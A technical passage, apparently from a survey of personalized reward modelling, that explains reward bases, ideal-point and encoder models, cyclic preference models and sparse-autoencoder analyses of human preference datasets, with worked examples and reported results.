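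More generally, K reward functions with simplex weights allow at most K − 1 independent directions of disagreement around a shared starting point. Part of the basis is needed to represent what all users have in common. *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity* (2026) builds on LoRe by separating this population component from the individual ones, and reports more accurate predictions than LoRe.

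Adding one function always makes up for restricting the weights to a simplex. For example, four users who each like or dislike brevity and formality might have reward heads (1, 1), (1, −1), (−1, 1) and (−1, −1). Signed weights need two functions, such as (1, 0) and (0, 1). Simplex weights need three, such as (−1, −1), (3, −1) and (−1, 3), which form a triangle containing all four users. The predictions are the same, but the three functions are harder to interpret because each mixes the two attributes, while signed weights allow one function for brevity and one for formality.

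The simplex constraint also helps when data is scarce. If a signed combination of the functions can explain all of a user's few choices, the Bradley–Terry fit keeps improving as the weights grow. Shenfeld and colleagues limit this growth by penalizing large weights. Simplex weights cannot exceed 1, although the rows of A can still grow during training.

### Choosing the rank

Bose and colleagues choose K by cross-validation from a range of 2 to 50, fitting the model at several ranks and keeping the one that predicts held-out choices best. Their PRISM experiment learns the basis from 643 users with an average of 3.84 pairs each, or roughly 2,470 pairs in total. A single reward head has 4,096 numbers, so it can fit all of these choices perfectly as long as the difference vectors are linearly independent, as they usually are when there are fewer vectors than coordinates. Accuracy on the training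 pairs would therefore be useless for choosing K. At K = 50, LoRe has about 237,000 parameters, which is small compared with the neural networks that Bose and colleagues test it against but large compared with the number of training pairs.

Overfitting can also happen one user at a time. Suppose A is fixed and a user has judged four pairs, so there are 16 possible sets of answers. The number of these that some choice of weights can reproduce perfectly depends on the rank:

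| Rank K | Signed weights | Simplex weights (at most) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 2 | 8 | 5 |
| 3 | 14 | 11 |
| 4 | 16 | 15 |
| 5 | 16 | 16 |

These counts follow from the geometry of the weights and do not come from the LoRe paper. The figures for signed weights assume that the four pairs have no special alignment. With four signed weights, the model can fit any four answers, even random ones. At K = 5, even simplex weights may be able to do so. In these cases, a perfect fit to four choices is no evidence of how the user will choose next.

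The shared functions can overfit too. If K is as large as the number of users, each user can have their own function, and nothing is shared. Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues (2025) warn about this for their own version of the model in *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features*. A new user needs functions that many people have in common, and a function fitted to one person's four comparisons is unlikely to help anyone else.

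Cross-validation guards against both problems, but the rank it selects does not measure how many dimensions human taste has. The rank depends on whether the weights can be negative and on the amount of data, because a real dimension may be too weak to estimate from a few thousand pairs. A rank chosen by testing on new pairs from the same users may also be too high for new users, whose preferences were not used to learn the functions.

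### More raters or more judgements from each rater

Barreto et al. developed the same factorisation independently of Bose et al. and Shenfeld et al. Their reward-feature model uses signed weights, and they train the whole language model along with the reward functions, so the functions are not limited to what a frozen embedding represents. They also ask whether a fixed number of comparisons should be divided among many raters or collected from a few who each judge more pairs.

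Suppose m raters judge n pairs each. For a fixed model, let L be its average loss over the whole population and L̂ its average loss on the collected data. Barreto and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

|L − L̂| ≤ (1/3m)[g + √(g² + 18gm(V₁/n + V₂))], with g = ln(2/δ).

V₁ measures how much the loss varies across judgements by the same rater, and V₂ how much the average loss varies between raters. More judgements per rater reduce only the V₁ term, so for a fixed group of raters the bound never reaches zero, even with unlimited comparisons. More raters reduce both terms. For a fixed total of mn comparisons, the bound is smallest when each comparison comes from a newly sampled rater (n = 1).

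With 10,000 comparisons in total and the made-up values V₁ = 0.04, V₂ = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, the bound is 0.043 for 100 raters who make 100 comparisons each, 0.011 for 1,000 raters who make 10 each, and 0.006 for 10,000 raters who make one each.

This is a good argument for recruiting many people, but collecting only one judgement from each (n = 1) cannot be the right design for learning a reward basis, because the data is then no better than pooled, anonymous pairs. The bound doesn't contradict this, because it describes how accurately we can estimate a fixed model's loss from the data, not how well we can learn a model from it.

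Barreto and colleagues prove a second bound that covers the choice of model, with an additional term for the size of the set of candidate models. To apply it to new users, they treat fitting a user's weights as part of the model, which requires a fresh set of comparisons from that user. A rater who contributes one judgement in the formula would therefore have to make several more in practice. Recruiting as many raters as possible is probably sensible, provided each one makes enough comparisons to estimate K weights.

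The analysis also covers the case where all users have the same taste. A model with user weights then has no advantage over a single reward and generally needs more data to reach the same accuracy.

### Tests with simulated users

Barreto and colleagues tested their model on simulated users. They calculated 13 features of each response in UltraFeedback, including its length, the proportion of adverbs and the proportion of words that are synonyms of words in the prompt. Each user likes or dislikes each feature, which gives 2¹³, or 8,192, possible users. A user always chooses the response with the higher total score. The model had no access to the 13 features and had to learn its own from the users' choices.

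In the standard setting, 60 simulated raters supplied the training data and 500 other users served as the test. The version with 32 learned features reached these accuracies after fitting a new user's weights:

| Comparisons from the new user | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| 1 | 54.8% |
| 5 | 58.9% |
| 10 | 70.5% |
| 30 | 76.6% |
| 90 | 79.0% |

The 99% confidence interval for the 30-comparison figure is almost 8 points either way, so the gain from 10 to 30 comparisons is uncertain. The model's accuracy hardly fell as users' tastes became more varied, as long as it had at least 32 features. That is more than twice the number used to construct the users, which is another reason not to treat the best rank as a count of underlying criteria.

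Accuracy rose when the number of raters increased from 20 to 100, as the theory predicts. But Barreto and colleagues also lengthened the training in proportion, to keep the number of judgements per rater roughly constant. The 100 raters therefore supplied about five times as many judgements as the 20, and the experiment does not show whether the extra raters or the extra judgements mattered more. A direct test would vary the number of raters while keeping the total number of judgements fixed.

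Barreto and colleagues also trained an ordinary reward model on the pooled choices, froze it, and fitted a new final layer to 10 comparisons from each test user. The adapted model did no better than the original pooled model, whereas the reward-feature model was right about 70% of the time. They conclude that features learned without distinguishing users cannot capture how users differ. If so, the same limitation applies to LoRe's linear version, whose embeddings come from a reward model trained the same way. But the new final layer had 1,024 weights to fit from 10 comparisons, compared with 32 for the reward-feature model. It may have failed for lack of data, even if the frozen features contained the necessary information. Learning a small basis on the same frozen features from all 60 raters would distinguish between these explanations.

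They also gave 10 of a user's choices to Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4o, two language models that are now old, and asked them to predict the next one. Both performed at about chance. This is weak evidence about human preferences, because the simulated tastes concern features such as the proportion of vowels, which a language model would struggle to notice and few people care about.

For a more realistic test, Barreto and colleagues used existing reward models as the users, eight for UltraFeedback and ten for PersonalLLM. They learned the features from all but one of these models, then fitted weights for the remaining one from 50 comparisons. In most cases, the result matched or clearly beat both the pooled reward and the version with a new final layer. However, they removed every pair on which two or fewer models disagreed with the majority. With eight models, this leaves only pairs that split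 them 5–3 or 4–4, where a single reward is bound to do badly. They expect a larger advantage with real individuals, because each reward model averages over many people's tastes. The advantage could also be smaller, since a reward model always ranks the same pair the same way and people often do not.

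## Ideal points, user encoders and cyclic preferences

With the linear reward functions in LoRe's experiments, a user always wants more of a quality or always wants less of it. Ana gives brevity a positive weight, so under this model she would prefer a ten-word answer to a hundred-word one and a single word to both. Most people probably want an answer that is neither too short nor too long. Three models from 2024 represent preferences in other ways. PAL uses distance from an ideal response, Variational Preference Learning calculates a vector from a user's past choices, and the General Preference Model compares two responses without scoring each one separately. Their original results are now mainly of historical interest because they used language models that are now old, but recent papers still discuss or extend all three.

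### Directions and ideal points

Psychologists worked out two geometries of preference long before language models. In the vector model that Ledyard Tucker described in 1960, each item is a point, each person is a direction, and a person prefers whichever item lies further along their direction. A reward head has the same geometry, because wᵀφ measures how far an embedding lies along w. In the model Clyde Coombs proposed in 1950, each person is also a point, called the ideal point, and prefers the item closest to it. Folding a line of items at a person's ideal point puts the items in that person's order of preference. Coombs's method, which he called unfolding, works backwards from many people's rankings to the original line.

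Suppose three responses differ only in length and have 50, 150 and 400 words. Coombs's model allows four rankings:

| Ideal length | Ranking, best first |
|---|---|
| Under 100 words | 50, 150, 400 |
| 100 to 225 words | 150, 50, 400 |
| 225 to 275 words | 150, 400, 50 |
| Over 275 words | 400, 150, 50 |

Tucker's model allows only the top and bottom rows, apart from complete indifference. Neither model allows a ranking with the 150-word response last, so if many people ranked it last, length alone could not explain their choices. Both models can represent someone who wants the shortest possible answer, because an ideal point far beyond all the responses gives the same ranking as a direction.

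### Prototype users in PAL

Chen, Rege and colleagues (2024), in *PAL*, apply ideal points to preference pairs. Distances between a language model's embeddings need not match what people consider similar, so they train a small network f that maps the embeddings to a new space. They also learn K prototype points, p₁ to p_K, which all users share. User i's ideal point is a weighted average of the prototypes,

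aᵢ = ∑ₖ wᵢₖpₖ,

with simplex weights. In the version they call Model A, the chance that user i prefers y₁ to y₂ is

σ(‖f(x, y₂) − f(aᵢ)‖² − ‖f(x, y₁) − f(aᵢ)‖²).

The response nearer to the ideal point is more likely to win. Training adjusts f, the prototypes and all the user weights together. As in LoRe, a new user needs only K new weights.

If one prototype prefers 50 words and another prefers 400, a user who weights them 0.7 and 0.3 has an ideal length of 155 words, assuming f leaves lengths unchanged. Mixing a linear reward for brevity with a linear reward for length in the same proportions would instead produce a user who always prefers the shorter response.

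Model A is still closer to a reward basis than it looks. Write g for f(x, y) and b for f(aᵢ). Then

−‖g − b‖² = 2bᵀg − ‖g‖² − ‖b‖².

The last term is the same for every response, so it cancels in a comparison. The remaining reward is a weighted sum of the coordinates of g, with user weights 2b, plus a term −‖g‖² that all users share. The preference for a middle value arises because the shared term penalises extremes, while the user's weights determine where the best point lies. The PAL paper does not include this expansion. If f gave every response a vector of the same length, the shared term would cancel too, leaving Tucker's model.

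In Model B, the ideal point depends on the prompt, and the model compares directions instead of distances. K learned functions g₁ to g_K each turn a prompt into a direction, and the user's reward is

∑ₖ wᵢₖ f(y)ᵀgₖ(x).

This formula is simply a reward basis with simplex weights and non-linear reward functions.

Chen and colleagues tested Model B on simulated users with interests such as art, literature or mathematics, who said whether they agreed with a statement. Accuracy approached 100% once the model had as many prototypes as there were interests. But each interest had 10,000 users, and in the main runs each user answered 1,000 questions. In another experiment, they put colour filters on images and simulated two groups who liked different filters. Model B reached 95.2%, compared with 75.4% for a single reward.

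The result on real people's judgements of text was very different. On a reduced version of Reddit TLDR, Model A's accuracy for users in the training data was 59.3% with one prototype, 59.7% with five and 59.5% with ten. The number of prototypes made just as little difference for users outside the training data, to whom the model assigned the average ideal point.

Chen and colleagues suspect that the data contain too little disagreement. The researchers who collected Reddit TLDR gave workers a strict rubric and kept only those who agreed often enough with the researchers' own answers. In a dataset of image preferences, people who judged the same pair disagreed on 701 of 12,487 pairs. This explanation is reasonable, but the result would look the same if PAL were bad at finding real differences. So far, the evidence that prototypes correspond to anything comes from datasets in which researchers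 created the groups themselves. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice*, a 2026 review, places PAL in a long tradition of ideal-point models in political science and psychometrics, but that history cannot show what a prototype learned from chatbot data means.

### A vector calculated from past choices

PAL and LoRe have to fit new weights for every new user. Poddar, Wan and colleagues (2024), in *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning*, train a network, the encoder, to calculate a user's vector directly from a few choices. Their papers and others write this latent vector as z, but here it is h, because z already stands for the difference vector. Variational Preference Learning (VPL) works as follows:

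1. A frozen language model produces embeddings of the responses in several preference pairs from one user.
2. A small network turns each pair, with its label, into a single vector.
3. An attention layer combines these vectors, giving more weight to some pairs than to others. The output is a mean μⱼ and a standard deviation sⱼ for each coordinate of h.
4. The model draws h from the normal distribution with those means and standard deviations.
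5. A second network takes h and the embedding of a new response and calculates the reward r(x, y, h).

The spread in step 3 represents uncertainty about the user, and should be large when the choices reveal little. During evaluation, the re-implementation in *SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs* (2025) sets the spread to zero, so the same choices always give the same vector. Because the second network is non-linear, the coordinates of h don't necessarily act as weights on separate rewards, and one coordinate could, for example, change how much another matters.

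Training maximises

E[log σ(r(x, y_c, h) − r(x, y_r, h))] − β · KL.

The first term rewards correct predictions of the user's choices. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the encoder's distribution is from a fixed prior, and β sets the strength of this penalty. With a standard normal prior, the penalty for one user is

KL = ½ ∑ⱼ (μⱼ² + sⱼ² − 1 − ln sⱼ²).

It is zero only if every mean is 0 and every standard deviation is 1, in which case h carries no information about the user.

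### Why the coordinates have no fixed meaning

The density of a standard normal distribution depends only on the length of h, so rotating h doesn't change it. Suppose the encoder has learned to place Ana at (2, 1) and Ben at (−2, 1), with brevity as the first coordinate and formality as the second. Rotating both points by 45° moves Ana to about (0.71, 2.12) and Ben to (−2.12, −0.71). Each point's squared distance from the origin is still 5, so the μⱼ² terms of the penalty add up to the same total. If the reward network first rotates h back, every prediction also stays the same. Both coordinates now mix brevity and formality, and the prior doesn't favour the original coordinates over the rotated ones.

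VPL's encoder, however, gives each coordinate its own standard deviation and cannot represent correlations between coordinates. If the uncertainty about Ana is greater for formality than for brevity, the rotated distribution has a correlation that the encoder cannot produce. Training may therefore favor axes that make the uncertainty easy to describe, but there is no reason for those axes to match qualities that people can name. Reversing a coordinate or swapping two of them would still change nothing.

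### What VPL learned from simulated users

Poddar and colleagues had no large dataset of real users with different preferences, so they simulated users. In their Pets dataset, all users like birds best and rabbits least, but some prefer dogs to cats and others prefer cats to dogs. On the cat and dog pairs, VPL with GPT-2 was 100% accurate, while a single reward model was 63% accurate.

UltraFeedback-P is harder. Each simulated user judges responses by only one of GPT-4's scores in UltraFeedback. In the two-user version, UF-P-2, one user judges by helpfulness and the other by honesty. UF-P-4 adds one user for instruction-following and one for truthfulness. Poddar and colleagues removed all UF-P-2 pairs on which the two users agreed. A single reward can therefore match only one of the two users on any pair, so its expected accuracy is about 50%.

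Later, Kim and Kim (2026), in *Swap-guided Preference Learning for Personalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, repeated the comparison with newer language models. The advantage had disappeared:

| Study | Test set | Language model | Single reward | VPL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poddar and colleagues | UF-P-2 | GPT-2 | 49.8% | 74.8% |
| Poddar and colleagues | UF-P-2 | Llama-2-7B | 47.2% | 76.4% |
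| Poddar and colleagues | UF-P-4 | GPT-2 | 53.5% | 61.5% |
| Kim and Kim | UF-P-2 | Llama-3.2-3B | 62.3% | 62.4% |
| Kim and Kim | UF-P-2 | Llama-3.1-8B | 62.6% | 62.7% |
| Kim and Kim | UF-P-4 | Llama-3.2-3B | 57.1% | 57.0% |
| Kim and Kim | UF-P-4 | Llama-3.1-8B | 57.4% | 57.1% |

The two studies are not directly comparable. If two equally common users disagree on every pair, no single reward can reach 62% accuracy, so Kim and Kim's version of UF-P-2 evidently has a different mix of pairs. Kim and Kim also did not try β = 0, the setting Poddar and colleagues list for their UltraFeedback-P experiments. With β = 0, the Gaussian prior has no effect, so the best-known text results for VPL do not test the prior.

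Kim and Kim attribute the failure to posterior collapse, in which the encoder's output hardly changes from one user to another. They say this happens because a few noisy choices are hard to summarise in a vector, and because the reward network can predict many choices from the text alone. They count a coordinate as active if its mean varies noticeably between users. On UF-P-4, no coordinate was active at any of the three penalty weights (β) they tried. The penalty doesn't seem to fully explain the collapse, though. On UF-P-2 with the smaller Llama model, the share of active coordinates was 0% at the weakest setting, 88% at the middle one and 14% at the strongest. Accuracy stayed between 62.0% and 62.4% at all three settings, so it did not improve even when most coordinates were active.

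Kim and Kim's remedy starts from an invented opposite user, whose chosen and rejected responses are all swapped. When VPL worked on Pets, this swap reversed the signs of the means and left the spread almost unchanged. Kim and Kim add a term to the training objective that encourages this pattern, make the encoder's distribution more flexible, and let the influence of h vary by user. Compared with a single reward, these changes together raised accuracy by between four and five percentage points on UF-P-4 and by about one point on UF-P-2. They do not give the coordinates a meaning, because the opposite user's mean is still the exact reverse of the original user's after any rotation.

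When VPL works, its vectors contain information about users. Poddar and colleagues show that the vectors for the two kinds of user in UF-P-2 form separate clusters. But the vector had 512 coordinates in the GPT-2 experiments, and the clusters don't show what any one coordinate represents. The encoder's input also came from a small fixed pool of pairs, 100 for GPT-2 and 16 for Llama 2. The encoder could have learned which answers to those pairs identify each kind of user, without representing helpfulness or honesty in general. Neither study tests whether individual coordinates correspond to attributes, and both test VPL on simulated users.

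### Preferences that go in a circle

PAL and VPL give each response a score for each user. If A scores higher than B and B higher than C, A must score higher than C. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models*, drop this requirement. Their General Preference Model gives each response a vector v, the preference embedding, and calculates a score only for a pair. In two dimensions, with v₁ = (a, b) and v₂ = (c, d), the score of the first response against the second is

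s(y₁ ≻ y₂) = ad − bc,

and the chance that the first response wins is σ(s). Swapping the responses reverses the sign of the score. Mathematicians call this property skew symmetry, and it ensures that the two chances add up to 1. For vectors of length 1, the score is the sine of the angle from v₁ anticlockwise to v₂.

Take three responses A, B and C whose vectors have length 1 and point at 0°, 120° and 240°:

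| Comparison | Angle from first to second | Score | Chance that the first wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| A against B | 120° | 0.866 | 70% |
| B against C | 120° | 0.866 | 70% |
| C against A | 120° | 0.866 | 70% |

A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, as in rock, paper, scissors. A scalar reward cannot reproduce this, because it would need r(A) > r(B) > r(C) > r(A). The differences r(A) − r(B), r(B) − r(C) and r(C) − r(A) always add up to zero, whereas the scores here add up to about 2.6. If each pair is compared equally often, the best Bradley–Terry fit gives all three responses the same reward and predicts a 50% win rate for every pair. Zhang and colleagues use the opposite sign in some of their formulas, which only reverses the direction of the cycle.

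The model can also represent ordinary rankings. If all the vectors lie within less than half a circle, the one furthest clockwise beats all the others, and no cycle can occur. The preferences in a cycle can also have probabilities above 70%. During training, Zhang and colleagues divide the score by 0.1, so a score of 0.866 gives a probability above 99.9%.

For more dimensions, they use k blocks of two coordinates. *General Preference Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adopts the same structure and gives each block its own score. The total is

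s = ∑ₗ λₗ(x)(aₗdₗ − bₗcₗ),

where λₗ(x) is a scale that a small network calculates from the prompt. A block can therefore matter a lot for one prompt and hardly at all for another. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026), which also builds on the model, states that it can represent cycles in more than two dimensions. The example above shows that two are enough.

### Where the cycles come from

A person's preferences might be cyclic because they apply different criteria to different pairs of responses. But pooled data can contain cycles even if nobody's own preferences do. Suppose one person ranks three responses A, B, C, another ranks them B, C, A, and a third ranks them C, A, B. Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. The General Preference Model would fit these majorities well with a single cycle, while a model that uses the identity of each annotator would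 fit three consistent rankings.

Zhang and colleagues tested their General Preference Model on preference cycles they constructed from UltraFeedback scores by switching criteria. For example, A might score higher than B on honesty, B higher than C on helpfulness, and C higher than A on honesty. On four such datasets of 216 to 363 examples each, their model was 100% accurate, while a Bradley–Terry model was 50% to 63% accurate. A scalar reward, which the Bradley–Terry model uses, can get at most two of the three comparisons in a cycle right, so 63% is close to the best it could do. They report testing on different comparison pairs from the training dataset, after 50 passes through the training data. The result shows that the General Preference Model can represent cycles, as the mathematics already implies, but not that people's preferences contain them.

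They also report better results on RewardBench. With Gemma-2B-it, average accuracy rose from 74.9% for a Bradley–Terry model to 80.3% with one block and 82.3% with three. With Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, it rose from 90.6% to 91.4% with one block and 91.9% with four. Cycles are unlikely to explain these gains, because each RewardBench item compares only two responses and a cycle requires at least three. The additional coordinates may instead make the model easier to train.

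Zhang and colleagues suggest that each block can capture a different aspect of preference, such as helpfulness, correctness or style. They do not test this, and nobody else seems to have published a test. Rotating all the vectors in a block by the same angle changes no score, so a single coordinate cannot have a fixed meaning, and a block is the smallest unit that could. Their results offer little indirect support. Most of the improvement with Gemma came from the first block, and adding a fourth block lowered accuracy to 81.0%. If different prompts called for different aspects, the prompt-dependent scales should help, but with vectors of length 1 they added at most 1.3 percentage points and sometimes nothing.

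Length may account for some of what the model learned. Zhang and colleagues trained a chatbot with each kind of Gemma-based reward model, and GPT-4-turbo compared the chatbots' answers with reference answers. After three rounds of their own training method, the chatbot trained with the General Preference Model won 48.3% of the comparisons and the one trained with Bradley–Terry rewards won 44.2%, but the first chatbot's answers were about 20% longer. Correcting for length reversed the order, with 37.7% for the General Preference Model and 42.2% for Bradley–Terry.

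## Sparse features and written descriptions of preferences

Rotating VPL's user vectors or a block of the General Preference Model can leave every prediction unchanged, so their coordinates have no fixed meaning. Researchers who want dimensions that people can interpret have tried two other approaches. Some learn features that are each active in only a few pairs, then ask a language model to describe them. Others first ask a language model for possible reasons for a preference, then look for a direction in embedding space that matches each reason.

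### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder is a network that rewrites a vector as a sum of a few directions, which it picks from a dictionary of directions learned from the data. Researchers have mostly used it to interpret the internal activity of language models. For an embedding x, it calculates

f = Top_q(E(x − b)) and x̂ = Df + b.

The encoder E turns the embedding into M numbers, one for each feature in the dictionary. Top_q keeps the q largest and sets the rest to zero. Each column of D is the direction of one feature, so x̂ is a weighted sum of at most q directions plus a constant vector b. Training adjusts E, D and b to minimize the reconstruction error ‖x − x̂‖², and needs no labels.

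The dictionary usually has many more features than the embedding has coordinates. If all the features could be active at once, the network could copy its input without learning anything. The limit q prevents this, so the network has to find directions that each describe some of the data well on their own. Some versions replace the fixed limit with a penalty on the total activation.

A small example shows how the result differs from principal components. Suppose half of all pairs differ only in brevity, with difference vectors of (1, 0) or (−1, 0), and the other half differ only in bullet point use, with difference vectors of (0.6, 0.8) or (−0.6, −0.8). The two directions overlap, perhaps because lists tend to be short. The first principal component is (0.89, 0.45), halfway between the two directions, and the second is (−0.45, 0.89). Neither component matches brevity, so a pair that differs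 only in brevity has a non-zero score on both.

If only one direction may be active per pair, the first principal component leaves a squared error of 0.2 on every pair. A dictionary of (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8) leaves no error, so a sparse autoencoder's training objective favors it. This works because each pair differs in just one quality. If short responses nearly always had bullet points too, a single feature for the combination would reconstruct the pairs just as well.

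### Features of the difference between two responses

Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's in My Human Feedback?*, apply sparse autoencoders to seven preference datasets. These include HH-RLHF, PRISM, Community Alignment, a collection of Reddit comments, and LMArena, a website where visitors vote between the answers of two chatbots. They removed questions with objectively correct answers, such as mathematics and coding, because text embeddings are unlikely to represent correctness. For each dataset, the method works as follows:

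1. Put the two responses in random order, calculate their embeddings and subtract the embedding of response B from that of response A. The embedding model, OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small, produces 1,536 numbers.
2. Train a sparse autoencoder on these differences, with 32 features of which four are active in an average pair.
3. For each feature, show GPT-5 five pairs with very high values and ask what distinguishes the two responses. Repeat this to get five candidate descriptions.
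4. Give each description to a smaller model, GPT-5-mini, which reads 300 other pairs and marks the response that fits the description better, or neither. The correlation between these marks and the feature's values is the description's fidelity. Keep the best description, and drop the feature if the correlation is not statistically significant.
5. Estimate how each remaining feature affects people's choices.

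The first four steps do not use people's choices, because the order of the responses is random. Uncentred principal components do not use them either, but Movva and colleagues build a distinction between measurable and expressed preferences into their method. Measurable preferences are the features from the first four steps. They capture how the responses differ, and therefore which preferences the dataset could reveal. For example, if both responses are always equally formal, the dataset cannot show whether annotators prefer formality. Expressed preferences are the features that predict which response people chose.

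The last step is a logistic regression. With f for the value of a feature and ℓ for the difference in word count, the chance that response A wins is

σ(α + βf + γℓ).

The coefficient β measures how the feature relates to choices with length held constant. Without the length term, features that resemble length appear among the expressed preferences.

Two changes adapt the autoencoder to comparisons. First, a feature can be negative, and its sign shows which response has more of the quality. Standard versions often allow only positive activations, so they need one feature for "A has more emojis" and another for "B has more emojis". Second, the dictionary is far smaller than the embedding. Increasing it from 32 to 128 features did not improve predictions of people's choices, and the share of features that were both well described and distinct from the others fell from 39% to 29%. But the larger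 dictionary produced a greater total number of distinct features, with 72 on Community Alignment compared with 24 for the smaller one. The size of 32 was therefore chosen for convenience and should not be read as an estimate of how many dimensions exist.

### How well the descriptions fit

Movva and colleagues ran the same steps with two other sets of 32 directions: the leading principal components and the embedding coordinates with the largest variance. These are the averages over the seven datasets:

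| Directions | Mean fidelity | Features with a significant description |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoder | 0.33 | 19.6 of 32 |
| Coordinates with the largest variance | 0.20 | 12.7 of 32 |
| Principal components | 0.13 | 4.9 of 32 |

This is the most direct evidence so far that principal components of ordinary text embeddings are hard to put into words. Even single coordinates, which nobody designed to mean anything, were easier to describe.

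The comparison somewhat favours sparse features because the test uses only pairs in which a feature's value is not zero. For a sparse feature, that is about one pair in eight, and in those pairs the feature is among the strongest. A principal component is nonzero in every pair, so its 300 pairs include many in which it hardly matters. Testing each component on the eighth of pairs where it is strongest would be fairer. But the single coordinates had the same disadvantage and still beat the principal components, so the disadvantage cannot fully explain why the principal components did worse.

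A description can pass the significance test and still match its feature only loosely. With 300 pairs and a correction for testing 32 features, a correlation of about 0.18 is enough to pass. The mean fidelity of 0.33 implies that a description accounts for only about 11% of the variation in a typical feature. Movva and colleagues acknowledge that a short text rarely captures a whole feature, and they recommend looking at examples before drawing conclusions.

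They also repeated the HH-RLHF analysis with a different embedding model, and again with a different random starting point. In both cases, they matched each feature to the one with the most similar description in the other run and found close counterparts. The examples they print are convincing, but most concern refusing, giving vague answers or asking questions, and such features would be hard to miss in that dataset.

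### How much of the choices the features explain

To measure prediction, Movva and colleagues use the AUC. This is the chance that the model gives response A a higher probability of winning in a random pair that A won than in a random pair that A lost. Guessing gives 0.5. They compared the sparse features with a regression on all 1,536 numbers of the embedding difference, and with a reward model that they fine-tuned from the three-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.2:

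| Dataset | Sparse features | Full embeddings | Reward model | Features' share of the reward model's gain over guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LMArena | 0.700 | 0.712 | 0.716 | 93% |
| PRISM | 0.671 | 0.674 | 0.722 | 77% |
| Community Alignment | 0.687 | 0.711 | 0.769 | 70% |
| Reddit | 0.717 | 0.770 | 0.833 | 65% |
| HH-RLHF | 0.587 | 0.647 | 0.789 | 30% |
| Average | 0.672 | 0.703 | 0.766 | 67% |

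On average, the features retain 84% of what the full embeddings can predict and 67% of what the reward model can predict. About two thirds of the gap between the features and the reward model remains when the full embeddings are used, so the autoencoder accounts for the smaller part of the loss. In HH-RLHF, the regression uses only the responses, but whether a refusal is right depends on the request. Allowing the prompt and response embeddings to interact raised the AUC from 0.647 to 0.674, still far below the reward model's.

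The prediction scores appear to use all 32 features, because the average of four active features per pair is for the whole set. About 12 features per dataset failed the description test, so the features a person could interpret probably account for somewhat less than 84% of the signal.

Some annotators for Community Alignment explained their choices in writing, and the method never used these explanations. In a sample of 5,000 pairs, GPT-5 judged that 60.4% of the explanations matched at least one of the four active features, compared with 33.3% for four randomly drawn inactive features. In one match, the annotator wrote that a list made a cycling route easier to follow, and the strongest feature was the use of lists. This gap is good evidence that the features often correspond to what people notice. The high match rate for random features also shows that a broad description, such as one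 about direct and practical suggestions, can easily match an explanation.

Finally, three machine learning researchers from outside the project rated 47 features that predicted choices. By the median rating, all 47 were interpretable and 41 were helpful for understanding what people prefer. These ratings test whether the descriptions make sense to a reader, not whether they are accurate.

### What the features show about datasets and people

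PRISM and Community Alignment gave annotators the same instruction, to start conversations about values, but their features are very different. PRISM's responses differ mainly in style, tone and willingness to answer, while Community Alignment's differ more in content, such as whether they recommend budget or luxury options. This is probably because PRISM's responses come from 21 language models, whereas Community Alignment's come from one model that was asked for four answers with diverse values. The choice of responses therefore limits which dimensions any method can find.

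The expressed preferences also vary. Here are some examples, with the change in the chance of winning when a response has the feature and length is held constant:

| Dataset | Feature | Change in win rate (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| LMArena | Uses headings, lists and bold text | +19 |
| LMArena | Refuses the request | −31 |
| HH-RLHF | Goes along with violent or illegal requests | −14 |
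| HH-RLHF | Expresses uncertainty or deflects | −14 |
| PRISM | Has a neutral, formal tone | +9 |
| PRISM | Declines to give opinions on controversial topics | −14 |
| Reddit | Uses informal language or slang | +7 |
| Community Alignment | Emphasises sustainability | −34 |

Some features have effects that change sign between datasets. For example, flippant jokes help a response on Reddit and LMArena but hurt it in HH-RLHF. In the large mixtures of datasets that Luo and colleagues and others analyse, opposite preferences in two sources partly cancel in the pooled fit, just as Ana's and Ben's do.

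A feature's description can be accurate about the text and still suggest the wrong reason for a preference, as the result for sustainability shows. Taken at face value, that result implies that the annotators for Community Alignment dislike environmental concern, yet 75% of them describe themselves as politically centrist or left-leaning. After reading examples, Movva and colleagues concluded that sustainability was irrelevant to most of the prompts where it came up. They do not claim that any feature causes people's choices.

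After finding a strong dislike of refusals on LMArena, Movva and colleagues took the 1,000 pairs where this feature was strongest, swapped the chosen and rejected responses, and retrained a reward model. In these pairs, one response refused a harmful request and the other often complied. The model's accuracy on the safety part of RewardBench 2, a newer version of RewardBench in which guessing gives 25%, rose from 8.9% to 46.2%. Accuracy on the other parts did not change noticeably. Selecting pairs by this feature had evidently identified the ones that trained the model to prefer unsafe answers.

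Community Alignment also records who made each choice, so the same features can show where people differ. Movva and colleagues let each annotator a have a separate coefficient β_a for each feature, drawn from a normal distribution with mean β and standard deviation τ. A large τ means that people disagree about the feature. The most divisive feature was writing in paragraphs instead of lists, with a mean of −0.37 and a τ of 0.42, compared with 0.22 for the next largest τ. Most annotators preferred lists, but an estimated 18% preferred paragraphs. When the researchers split the annotators into two halves and estimated τ for each, the features came out in a similar order, with a rank correlation of 0.77. Chance would not produce that agreement, so people really do differ on these named features.

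The researchers fitted the shared coefficients on annotators with few comparisons, then adjusted only the paragraph coefficient for each of the others. With 16 conversations from a person, the AUC on that person's remaining choices rose by only 1.1%. When only a few conversations were used, it helped to choose those in which the two responses differed most on the paragraph feature. The researchers limited the adjustment to formatting because adapting to political features could reinforce what a user already believes. The data were also too sparse to estimate many coefficients per person, and this is the only dataset on which they tested individual users.

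### Reward models built from a language model's features

Movva and colleagues use sparse features to analyse preference data. Two methods from 2025 use sparse features inside the reward model itself. Both take these features from a language model's internal states, so their dictionaries are much larger than Movva and colleagues' and are learned mostly from general text.

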